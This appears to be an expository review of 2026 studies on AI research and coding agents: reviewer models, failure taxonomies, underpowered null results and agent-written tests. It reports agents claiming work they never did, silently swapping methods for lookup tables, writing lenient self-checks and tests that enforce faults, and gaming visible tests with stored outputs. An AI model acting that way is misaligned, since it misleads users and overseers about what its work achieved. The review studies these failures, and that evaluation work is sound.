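Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults as a reviewer. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. In one condition it saw the paper and the task description, and in the other it also saw the logs and the code. The table gives the share of faulty projects it flagged, then the share of sound projects it flagged by mistake.

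| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

When the reviewer saw only the paper, it was right 51% of the time in the first version of the study and 55% in the later version, both close to chance. With logs and code, accuracy in the first version rose to 74%. The improvement is statistically significant for all four faults, but the evidence for two of them is weaker than the study states. It reports p-values below one in ten million for every fault, but the p-values calculated from its percentages are about 0.002 for benchmark selection and 0.001 for post-hoc selection.

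A flag based on the full record has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 (78/30), compared with 1.1 for a flag based on the paper. Half of these projects were faulty by design, but if only one submission in ten had a given fault, a flag from the reviewer with the full record would be wrong about 78% of the time. Such a reviewer could help an editor decide which papers to examine first but could not safely reject any by itself.

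The way the examples were made may exaggerate the advantage of logs. To create projects with leakage, the researchers changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, nobody could have found the leakage by reading it. Real leakage often leaves no trace in a paper either, but an implausibly high score sometimes reveals it.

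Human reviewers usually see only the paper, and they have accepted work from automated systems. Undark reports that three of four papers produced by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, with varying amounts of human input, passed double-blind review at a conference. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of automated research. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for the same kind of inspection in agent benchmarks, because a score alone may not show that the agent took a shortcut.

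### Forty-five ways to fail

The four-faults study covered two systems on one artificial task. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined newer agents on problems from real science. They started with 5,878 papers and turned 100 of them into tasks in seven scientific domains. They told each agent what earlier research had established and which question remained open, but not the paper's method or findings. In 30 tasks, the agent had a measurable target, such as the best published score. The other 70 were open-ended, and the evaluation was based on whether the work was rigorous and consistent rather than whether it matched the published answer.

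Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Six used Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, with models including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The other two were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Experts read complete runs, grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns, and classified the patterns by stage and by root cause. The stages are planning, retrieval of earlier work, execution, analysis, writing and review, with an extra category for failures that spread across stages, such as an early error that later steps build on. There are four root causes. Some failures are invisible in the final report, for instance when an agent claims a result that its code does not produce or describes a method that it never ran. Describing a method that was never run resembles The AI Scientist's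 undisclosed datasets.

A judge agent labelled all 800 runs. It could open the code, data and logs and execute programs, and it had to cite a file, line or number for every fault. The results below compare it with a single call to Claude Opus 5 on 50 runs that experts had also labelled.

| Agreement with the experts | Transcript in a single call | Judge agent with all files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its labels that were right | 70% | 85% |
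| Share of the experts' labels that it found | 64% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa, 45 patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa, four root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Together with the judge's overall accuracy of 92%, these figures imply that the experts found roughly 11 of the 45 failure patterns in a typical run. The patterns vary in seriousness, so a run with 11 of them may still have reached a correct conclusion, but few runs can have been free of faults.

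Fei and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that a judge needs access to the files. This fits the results of Luo and colleagues, but the two judges also differed in other ways. The judge agent worked through a detailed rubric over many steps, and a quality checker sent back weak analyses, so better instructions may explain part of its advantage. The agreement figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers validated the judge on the same 50 runs that the experts had used to develop the taxonomy, revising it over five rounds until they agreed (kappa 0.85).

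Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack what they call a metacognitive loop, in which an agent checks its work against its findings, revises what does not hold up, and questions its approach. This would explain why an agent can make a claim that its own log contradicts. But the conclusion rests partly on labels for depth of thought and adaptability, which they treat as less certain because experts found these patterns harder to judge than a contradiction between a report and a code file.

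Fei and colleagues attribute the deficit to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. The design cannot establish this. Six models shared one scaffold, no model ran under two, and all the agents followed the same six stages, so a weakness common to all three scaffolds would produce the same patterns. Comparing one model with and without compulsory checks in its scaffold would separate the two explanations. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a better scaffold could make up for the deficit.

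### Experiments that change while the code keeps running

It is hard to say when an agent doing open-ended research has departed from the right method, because many methods are acceptable. Reproducing a published experiment is simpler to judge, since the paper specifies what the agent should do. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 long reproduction runs in 12 areas of machine learning. It uses the term "methodological hallucination" for a silent departure from the planned experiment that undermines the experiment's logic while the code still runs.

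The observed failures fall into five classes. In some runs, agents silently reduced the data or the amount of training. In others, they replaced a learning component that didn't work with a lookup table or a function that already contained the answer. The program then finishes without an error and produces a plausible score, but the method in the paper never ran, so the score doesn't test it.

Agents also tested methods at a scale too small for their advantages to appear, and concluded that the methods did not work. Unlike most of the other errors described here, this one leads agents to reject a hypothesis that may be true. A positive control, such as a method already known to benefit from scale, would show whether the small experiment could detect such an advantage.

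Yu and colleagues show how a silent change can happen, using the example of a program that runs out of memory while processing images of 256 by 256 pixels. An agent could shrink the images to 64 by 64. The program would then run, but each image would have only a sixteenth of its pixels. If the paper claims that its method finds fine detail better than another method, the two may score the same because the smaller images contain little fine detail. The agent would then wrongly report that the claim had failed. A better repair is to process fewer images at a time and add up the results before each update of the model. This takes longer, but it saves memory and leaves the images unchanged.

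Yu and colleagues built a scaffold called ABE-Ralph to prevent the first kind of repair. Before any code runs, it turns the paper into a written contract that lists the required components, data, baselines, metrics and claims. One step searches for the authentic dataset and blocks the agent from creating a synthetic one. If the program crashes, the agent may change only settings that the contract leaves open. Afterwards, the run must pass all three of the scaffold's checks. The scaffold compares the scores with the published ones, checks the experiment's logic against the paper's hypotheses, and looks in the code for the required components.

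The contract works like a preregistration, but the comparison of scores creates a new difficulty. The new method has to beat or lose to the baseline just as it did in the paper, and its score must satisfy

|reproduced score − published score| / |published score| ≤ tolerance

A faithful reproduction of a mistaken paper would fail this check. A failure can therefore mean that the agent changed the experiment or that the published result was wrong, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again. If a laboratory discarded every run that failed, it would never discover that a paper did not replicate. The checks on the code and data do not have this weakness, because they test whether the agent ran the right experiment, whatever the result.

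ABE-Ralph completed 93% of the 30 reproductions without a fatal breakdown. This figure measures robust execution, which Yu and colleagues argue is not enough to show that a reproduction is faithful. In a separate set of discovery tasks, where the agent looked for a better method instead of copying one, it matched or exceeded the best published result in five of 23.

### Human papers with the same faults

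Human researchers make these mistakes too, as the Duke University chemotherapy model showed. The Princeton University article *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) describes flaws in how scientists use machine learning that have affected dozens of fields and thousands of papers. In response, 19 researchers recommended 32 practices.

Neither set of findings shows whether agents or people do worse. The thousands of flawed papers come from a much larger total, which Lyon does not give, and Luo and colleagues did not give their tasks to human researchers. A person asked to beat a score that nobody can beat might also look for an easier dataset. Comparing the two would require giving people and agents the same task, instructions and incentives.

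An automated system can record every experiment it runs, including the ones it leaves out of the paper, which can make its work easier to check. Human laboratories seldom have such a complete record. But an auditor can use the record only if the system's operators keep it and hand it over.

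## Open research questions where the agent must decide what counts as evidence

The systems that wrote machine-learning papers could choose their datasets and scores, but their tasks still came with a target. In open-ended research, an agent must also decide how large an experiment needs to be to settle a question and when a failure justifies dropping an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

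### Two unpublished papers

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with the open-source scaffold OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credits, separate computing time for experiments, web access and six days, including a one-day extension. The agents received the questions without hints about promising approaches.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The authors gave the agent's paper on this question 2 out of 6, a reject. The other was about TabPFN, a model that classifies the rows of a table, such as patient records, after reading some labelled examples. They gave the agent's paper on this question 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

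The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors.

### From six failed ideas to a claim of impossibility

TabPFN can lose accuracy without warning when new data come from a different population than the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that uses new, unlabelled data to detect a drop in accuracy, but doesn't go off when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to exploit a property particular to this kind of model.

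The agent's first ideas resembled the authors' early attempts. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then stopped looking for an alarm and argued that none of the required kind could exist. It had tested its ideas on real datasets to which it added artificial changes, and it used naturally changed data only in a final set of experiments.

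The agent claimed in its paper that looking inside the model gives no advantage over methods that ignore its internals. Viet Nguyen, who wrote the review, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. The individual null results were therefore probably right, but they were weak evidence about signals the agent had not tried.

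The paper also claimed that no alarm can detect a change in how labels relate to the data if the data stay the same. This is true, but it needed no experiment. The agent produced such a change by renaming every class as the next one. An alarm that sees no new labels receives the same information before and after the renaming, so it must behave the same way. A negative result was certain whether or not the model's internals were useful, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

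The one positive result was an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. It beat two published methods on artificial changes. On natural changes, its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing would score 0.5), and the agent did not compare it with the published methods. Nguyen considered the alarm a copy of earlier work and asked why the agent had reimplemented one of the competing methods when its code was public. A reimplementation may be weaker than the original, as in the audits of baselines.

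### What a small null result is worth

Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' negative results as underpowered. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent compares a signal in 20 changed and 20 unchanged datasets, and the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations. The standard error of the measured difference is

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

The true difference is therefore slightly less than one standard error, and statistical significance requires about two, so the test will detect it only about 15% of the time. A null result has a probability of 0.95 if there is no difference and 0.85 if there is one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of no difference is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. The table shows how this changes with more data, starting from even odds.

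| Cases per group | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of no difference after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50 | 32% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 100 | 56% | 2.2 | 68% |
| 175 | 80% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 290 | 95% | 19 | 95% |

With 20 cases per group, even a measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.64 standard deviations in each direction, so it could not rule out an effect twice as large as the real one. Six independent null results of this size about the same idea would give a combined ratio of only about 1.9, but the TabPFN agent's six failures concerned different ideas.

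Small tests are a sensible way to decide what to try next, but reporting their results as findings is a mistake, especially when the agent has resources left. The TabPFN agent finished with 59% of its model credits unspent.

### Caveats and new experiments

Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. In its final review of the TabPFN paper, it identified the central flaw, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

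The agents mostly responded to reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's account of its limitations. But adding a caveat does not strengthen the evidence for a claim. The agents needed to run a larger or different experiment to do that. Part of the problem was that the reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

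The agent studying personality had planned to explore three methods over about 40 hours but settled on the first after five hours. It trained models to show traits such as formality or cheerfulness, and measured success mainly by counting words typical of each trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure potentially circular. A model trained on formal text will use formal words even if the training gives no control over anything deeper.

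After the first review gave its draft 3 out of 10, however, the agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It then made a fair comparison by giving a rival method the same training budget as its own. The result overturned its headline claim, and it dropped the claim. Africa still rejected the paper but considered another of its results significant, namely that training could give a model the tone of one that has learned harmful behaviour without making it act harmfully.

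Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. A subagent invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, but they also gave up promising ideas when the evidence was too weak to decide. In the employment trial, by contrast, agents asked for a compelling finding usually produced one from data that contained no effects.

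It is less clear how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw was the problem. This agent recorded its hypotheses in advance, found a dataset with natural changes and reported a negative result honestly. But its experiments were again too small. It spent most of its credits moving from one hypothesis to another and scaled up a candidate only when little money was left. The $3,000 ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Neither this agent nor the first, which had stopped with money left, saved its resources for a decisive experiment.

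Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed the trace of a TabPFN run that they attribute to Opus 4.7. A language model labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Reviewing and writing the paper used about three quarters of the 14.5 million tokens counted, while thinking of solutions used about 22,000. Each output got only one label, so ideas that came up during other work could have gone uncounted. Pilditch and colleagues treat the missing labels as weak evidence that the agent did little of this thinking.

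### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Both agents turned to negative claims after their first ideas failed, but language models seldom start with them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the preprint had stated. They counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict no effect where one might expect an effect. In one example, the human author predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party. GPT-4o and o3 both predicted that it could.

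Human authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. Where the authors had proposed one, at least one of the 26 models also did in only 9.4% of cases. The published rates imply that the figure for all puzzles is lower still, at about 2%, so the models have some ability to tell when a null is plausible.

Of the study's 6,749 participating scientists, 5,259 gave usable ratings of the novelty and plausibility of the models' ideas, while a text classifier counted the nulls. The comparison may exaggerate the gap because the prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. The authors may also have had preliminary results that the models lacked. Still, the gap remained when models received more of the paper's introduction or could search the web.

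A researcher who predicts no effect has to design an experiment that would detect an effect if there were one. An agent that switches to arguing for a null result after its idea fails usually has only the experiments it ran for that idea, which may be far too small to detect an effect. The agent can therefore lack evidence for a null hypothesis even if it understands what one is.

Bao and colleagues also had models rate hypotheses. The models placed almost all of them in the upper middle of the scale, so the ratings did little to distinguish stronger hypotheses from weaker ones. Their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35.

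### Success declared despite failure

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of accepting an idea that their experiments have not supported. In 2025, the research lab Lossfunk tried to take four machine-learning ideas from conception to publication, and three of the four projects failed. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote the programs and papers.

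The agents sometimes reported success when the output showed that something had broken. They treated an error of exactly zero, or placeholder rewards, as confirmation of the hypothesis. In one case the baseline performed 95% below its established level, but the system tested the hypothesis anyway. In another project, the agents replaced a tree-search planner with a much simpler standard algorithm after training runs timed out, so they never tested the original idea.

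The fourth project produced a useful negative result. Its goal was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The method failed, and the agents investigated why. Well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector classifies prompts that get consistent answers as harmless. If this explanation is right, better safety training should make the detector worse, which another experiment could check. The TabPFN agent claimed that no alarm could work, but it gave no such explanation for most of its failures.

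A conference for papers written mainly by AI accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including the jailbreak paper. People had chosen the ideas, given some guidance and toned down the paper's claims. Lossfunk identified the failures by observation and did not count how often each occurred.

### How much two projects can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent fails. An agent with a 50% chance of success would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and even one with a 78% chance would do so about 5% of the time.

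The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an objection an outside reviewer could not have made. However, the more specific objections, such as the one to generalising from six signals, do not depend on the graders' preferences, and anyone can check them for the project whose records are public.

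The design may have encouraged weak negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had found no answer. A fault in OpenClaw also reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. No human attempted the same question in six days, so the comparison is with researchers who had months. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that this could have influenced their choices.

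### Newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open questions, nearly all from scientists with ties to American national laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to their own paper and set the conditions it had to meet. About half of the questions were exploratory, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer them. The table shows five of the nine agents. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models.

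| Model | Papers passing every integrity check | Integrity checks passed | Scientist's conditions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 60% |

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed at least one integrity check. In 68 of them, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. But missing any one condition was enough to fail, and 128 papers fell short partly because of inadequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments. On the scientific targets, 83 of the 135 papers fell short. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so the grading could have favoured it.

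Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one, Fable 5 had planned to test four methods at two problem sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check that used the program's list of experiments, and the check reported all 41 finished. The four missing experiments were not on the list, so the check would have passed whether or not the agent had carried out its plan.

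Lee and colleagues also fault agents in 34 runs for reporting a shortfall instead of trying to fix it. But when GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the scientist's targets and said so in its paper, it honestly reported a failed test. An agent that keeps changing its method until it reaches a target may reach it by luck, so it would need fresh data to confirm the result.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI set recent agents a harder target, which was to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper the agents had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. This is a single comparison, and it measures invention more than testing.

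### Agents that did sound work

The best evidence on the other side comes from a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, most of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. People provided the topics and computers but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that raters in blinded comparisons scored the agents' studies higher than recent human preprints for rigour and measured claims, but lower for novelty and significance. Most of the studies were about small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

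In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The choice of question also affects how much can be learned from a sound experiment. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers high for correctness, but all except one of their 20 reviews found that a reader could have partly foreseen the main answer from the way the study was set up. This predictability weakens the test even if the experiment is correct.

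## Software tests that agents write for their own code

Checking whether an agent's tests could have failed is easier in programming, where somebody can usually work out the right answer, than in open-ended research, where it is often unclear what the right answer would look like. The hypothesis is that the program is correct, and the test suite is the experiment. Each test pairs an input with an expected output and passes if the program's output matches.

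A test's expected output has to come from a source other than the program being tested, such as a definition, a stated requirement or a trusted older program. Software engineers call such a source an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

### Where the expected answer comes from

Suppose an agent writes a function that computes the median, the middle value of a sorted list. If the list has an even number of values, the median is the average of the two in the middle, but the agent's function returns the upper one. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The table shows three tests the agent might write.

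| Input | Expected answer | Faulty function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, from the definition | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, copied from the program's output | Passes | Fails |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5, from the definition | Fails | Passes |

The first test has the right expected answer, but its input doesn't trigger the fault. The second test's input does trigger it, but the agent copied the expected answer from the function's output. If the function had been correct, the agent would have copied 2.5 instead, and the test would still have passed. The test will also wrongly fail once somebody fixes the function. Copied answers are useful in regression testing, which checks that later edits haven't changed what the program does.

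### Tests written after the code

Early studies found that models mostly wrote tests that checked what the code did, not what it should do. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, concluded this from the expected answers that four models gave for code from 24 Java projects. The models did better when the tests had meaningful names, which carry some information about the programmer's intentions. Common practice encourages models to copy the code's behavior, since 15 of the 20 methods for generating expected answers that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed put the program under test in the prompt.

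Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes afterwards. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three standard sets of tasks, and kept faulty programs that failed no more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation and 25% when written in a new one. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests did not eliminate the difference.

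The expected outputs in the tests probably explain the difference. The number of tests does not, and neither does line coverage, which averaged at least 95% for every model in both conditions. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than tests written by models that had seen the code, but detected more. The models that had seen the code chose inputs that triggered faults but then expected the wrong output.

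Even a 25% detection rate is low. For faults like these, passing every test gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.75, or about 1.3, in favour of the program being correct. The researchers had chosen the hardest fault for each task, which lowers both rates. A model that misread the task when writing the code may also misread it again in a new conversation, even though the faulty code is no longer there.

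### Procedures that discard the revealing test

Some test-writing tools make this problem worse by accepting only tests that pass on the current code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the faulty code and the version before the change to write tests from, and could revise each test up to six times until it passed. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, like the second median test, by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and most of the rest behaved the same way on both versions.

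These figures reflect the acceptance rule more than the model's understanding. A revealing test fails on the faulty code by definition, so the usual tools would have discarded it. It counted here only because the researchers kept tests that still failed when the revisions ran out. The model also had little information about what the new code was meant to do. The study included only faults for which a language model had written a revealing test when it could see the correct version next to the faulty one.

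In one SciPy example, however, the code contained a strong hint that it was faulty. The planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error, but a programmer who found it would probably suspect the function.

Agents that repair software often run their code without stating any expected answer. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on 500 real software issues. For the issues Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. Printing a value can still be part of a test if the agent knows what the value should be and compares the two, but a print statement does not commit the agent to an answer in advance.

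Writing more tests made little difference to the outcome. GPT-5.2 almost never created a test file under the ordinary prompt, and it solved 359 issues both under that prompt and when told to create one. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when told not to write tests, but these differences could be due to chance. Agents in all conditions could run the project's existing tests, so the study does not show that testing is useless.

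### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite can fail. A tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as replacing "greater than 0" with "greater than 1", and runs the tests on each one. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. If a correct median function is changed to return the upper middle value, the test on 1, 2, 3 still passes and the mutant survives, but the test that expects 2.5 kills it. The mutants are positive controls because each is a known fault that a good suite should detect.

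But mutation testing treats the current program as correct. If the original median function is the faulty one, the copied test that expects 3 will kill a mutant that returns 2, which raises the score while enforcing the fault. Mutation testing also requires every test to pass on the original program, which excludes any test that reveals an existing fault. For this reason, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, rule it out for code that may already be faulty. Using about 100,000 tests by 11 models, they found that mutation scores help to compare models when the code is correct and the aim is to catch future mistakes. Coverage, the share of code that the tests run, was also informative in that setting but unreliable when the code might be faulty.

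An overall score also may not show which situations the tests leave out. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write tests for 895 complex Java functions. When negative numbers were relevant, the tests that ran included one only 24% of the time. The rate was 35% for missing values and 39% for empty inputs, compared with over 93% for true-or-false inputs. The tests rarely checked error-handling code.

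Models can find gaps in a set of tests when asked to. In Kiele's *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model received a correct program and its basic tests, and had to plant a fault that those tests would miss. A fuller set of tests confirmed that it succeeded with 88% of its mutants (the faulty versions) on one set of problems and 79% on another. To do this, the model has to work out how a program could be wrong and still pass, as a good tester does.

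### Giving the test author a list of requirements

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) varied what the test author knew. They wrote short descriptions of eight small functions, including a median, and left out some of the rules, such as what to do with an empty list. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of every function from the description alone. Hidden handwritten tests found faults in 30 of these 48 programs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under different instructions, always without seeing the code. It wrote one test per requirement, usually four or five per function, except in the second and fifth rows of the table.

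| What the test author received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Description, with a request to test thoroughly | 0 |
| The same, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Description, with a request to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Description, with a request to include invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Description, with random inputs checked against general properties | 28 |
| All requirements, as a paragraph | 27 |
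| All requirements, as a list with one test for each | 30 |

The list also led to better repairs. After the model used the failed tests to correct its code once, all 48 programs were correct, compared with 60% when the test author was given only the request for edge cases. The 48 programs come from eight tasks, so they are not independent. Across a larger set of 18 tasks, the final code was better with the list on nine tasks and equally good on the other nine (p = 0.002).

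Tests can also fail correct code. On three functions with less obvious rules, this happened in 33% of checks without the list and in none with it. On functions from Python's standard library, the rate without the list was 68%. Some of these false alarms reflect a convention that the test author had no way of knowing. For example, one of the three functions converts a number to a spreadsheet column name. The requirements specified only that the number should be positive, so it was reasonable to guess that 0 should produce an error. Without the list, the test author required an error in all three attempts, but the reference program returned an empty string.

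The same applies to part of the list's advantage, because the list supplied missing information. Nobody can deduce from the word "median" whether an empty input list should cause an error. The contrast between 0 and 18 is better evidence about understanding, because the prompts differed only by one sentence asking for invalid inputs and edge cases. The model could write tests that might fail, but it did not do so when asked only for thorough testing.

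The test author also sometimes knew a rule but missed a fault that broke it. One function split a list into chunks, whose size had to be at least 1. The test author tried a size of 0, which the faulty program rejected, and missed that the program accepted −1. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed those rules about invalid inputs from the list of rules, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs. When they added a wrong rule instead, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 expected answers were wrong.

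### Visible and held-out tests

If developers supply the tests, the agent may aim at passing them instead of at a working program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see the written requirements and a set of tests that each covered one feature. A held-out set combined the same features, as real users would. The measure is

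gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In about 2,000 runs with agents such as Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code on Opus 4.6, scores on the tests the agents could see were nearly always close to 100%, while scores on held-out tests varied widely. A high score on the visible tests was therefore little evidence that the program worked. The gap between the two scores was larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, which reflects the worst runs, rose by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

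In the most extreme case, an agent asked for a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table that returned stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software around the agent selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

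Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without meeting the user's goal. But they report that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not use columns created by its joining code. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an imperfect program written in good faith will usually have a gap too, as the real compiler did, with a gap of 10 points.

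Adding tests of combined features to the visible set helps distinguish a lack of guidance from a lack of ability. This cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. A small gap does not show understanding, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap also does not measure how well agents design their own tests, because the developers wrote the visible ones. An agent could have written tests of combined features, since the requirements said that users would combine them, but only its trace would show whether it did.

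A large test suite can leave out a whole kind of test, as happened with a compiler that Opus 4.6 had built earlier under human supervision. Its developers had relied on a standard collection of more than 900 valid programs, and the compiler passed them all. Like the students who tried only triples that went up by two, the developers had never tried a case that was supposed to fail. On the SpecBench tests the compiler scored 98% and 83%, and nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it compiled but should have rejected.

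### When nobody can write down the answer

Much of the code in a research project has an oracle, a way to determine the correct output. For example, a function that computes a median can be checked against the definition of a median, and doing so tests one of the auxiliary assumptions behind the result. The evidence on software applies directly to such code. It does not apply directly to whether a drug works or a training method generalises, because no list of requirements contains the answer.

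A researcher who doesn't know the correct output can still use a partial oracle, such as a known relation between two outputs. If every number in a list changes sign, the median should change sign too. The faulty function returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 and −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4, which exposes the fault even if nobody has worked out that the first median should be 2.5. Adding 10 to every number would not expose it, because the output would rise from 3 to 13, and a correct median would also rise by 10. Comparing the energy going into a simulated motor with the energy coming out was a check of the same kind. Researchers can also run positive and negative controls by applying an analysis to simulated data with a known effect and to data with none.

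General properties need care because a model may invent them. In the experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi, two of the 15 sets of properties rejected a correct program because they treated the Roman numeral IIII as an error, although the requirements did not say it was one.

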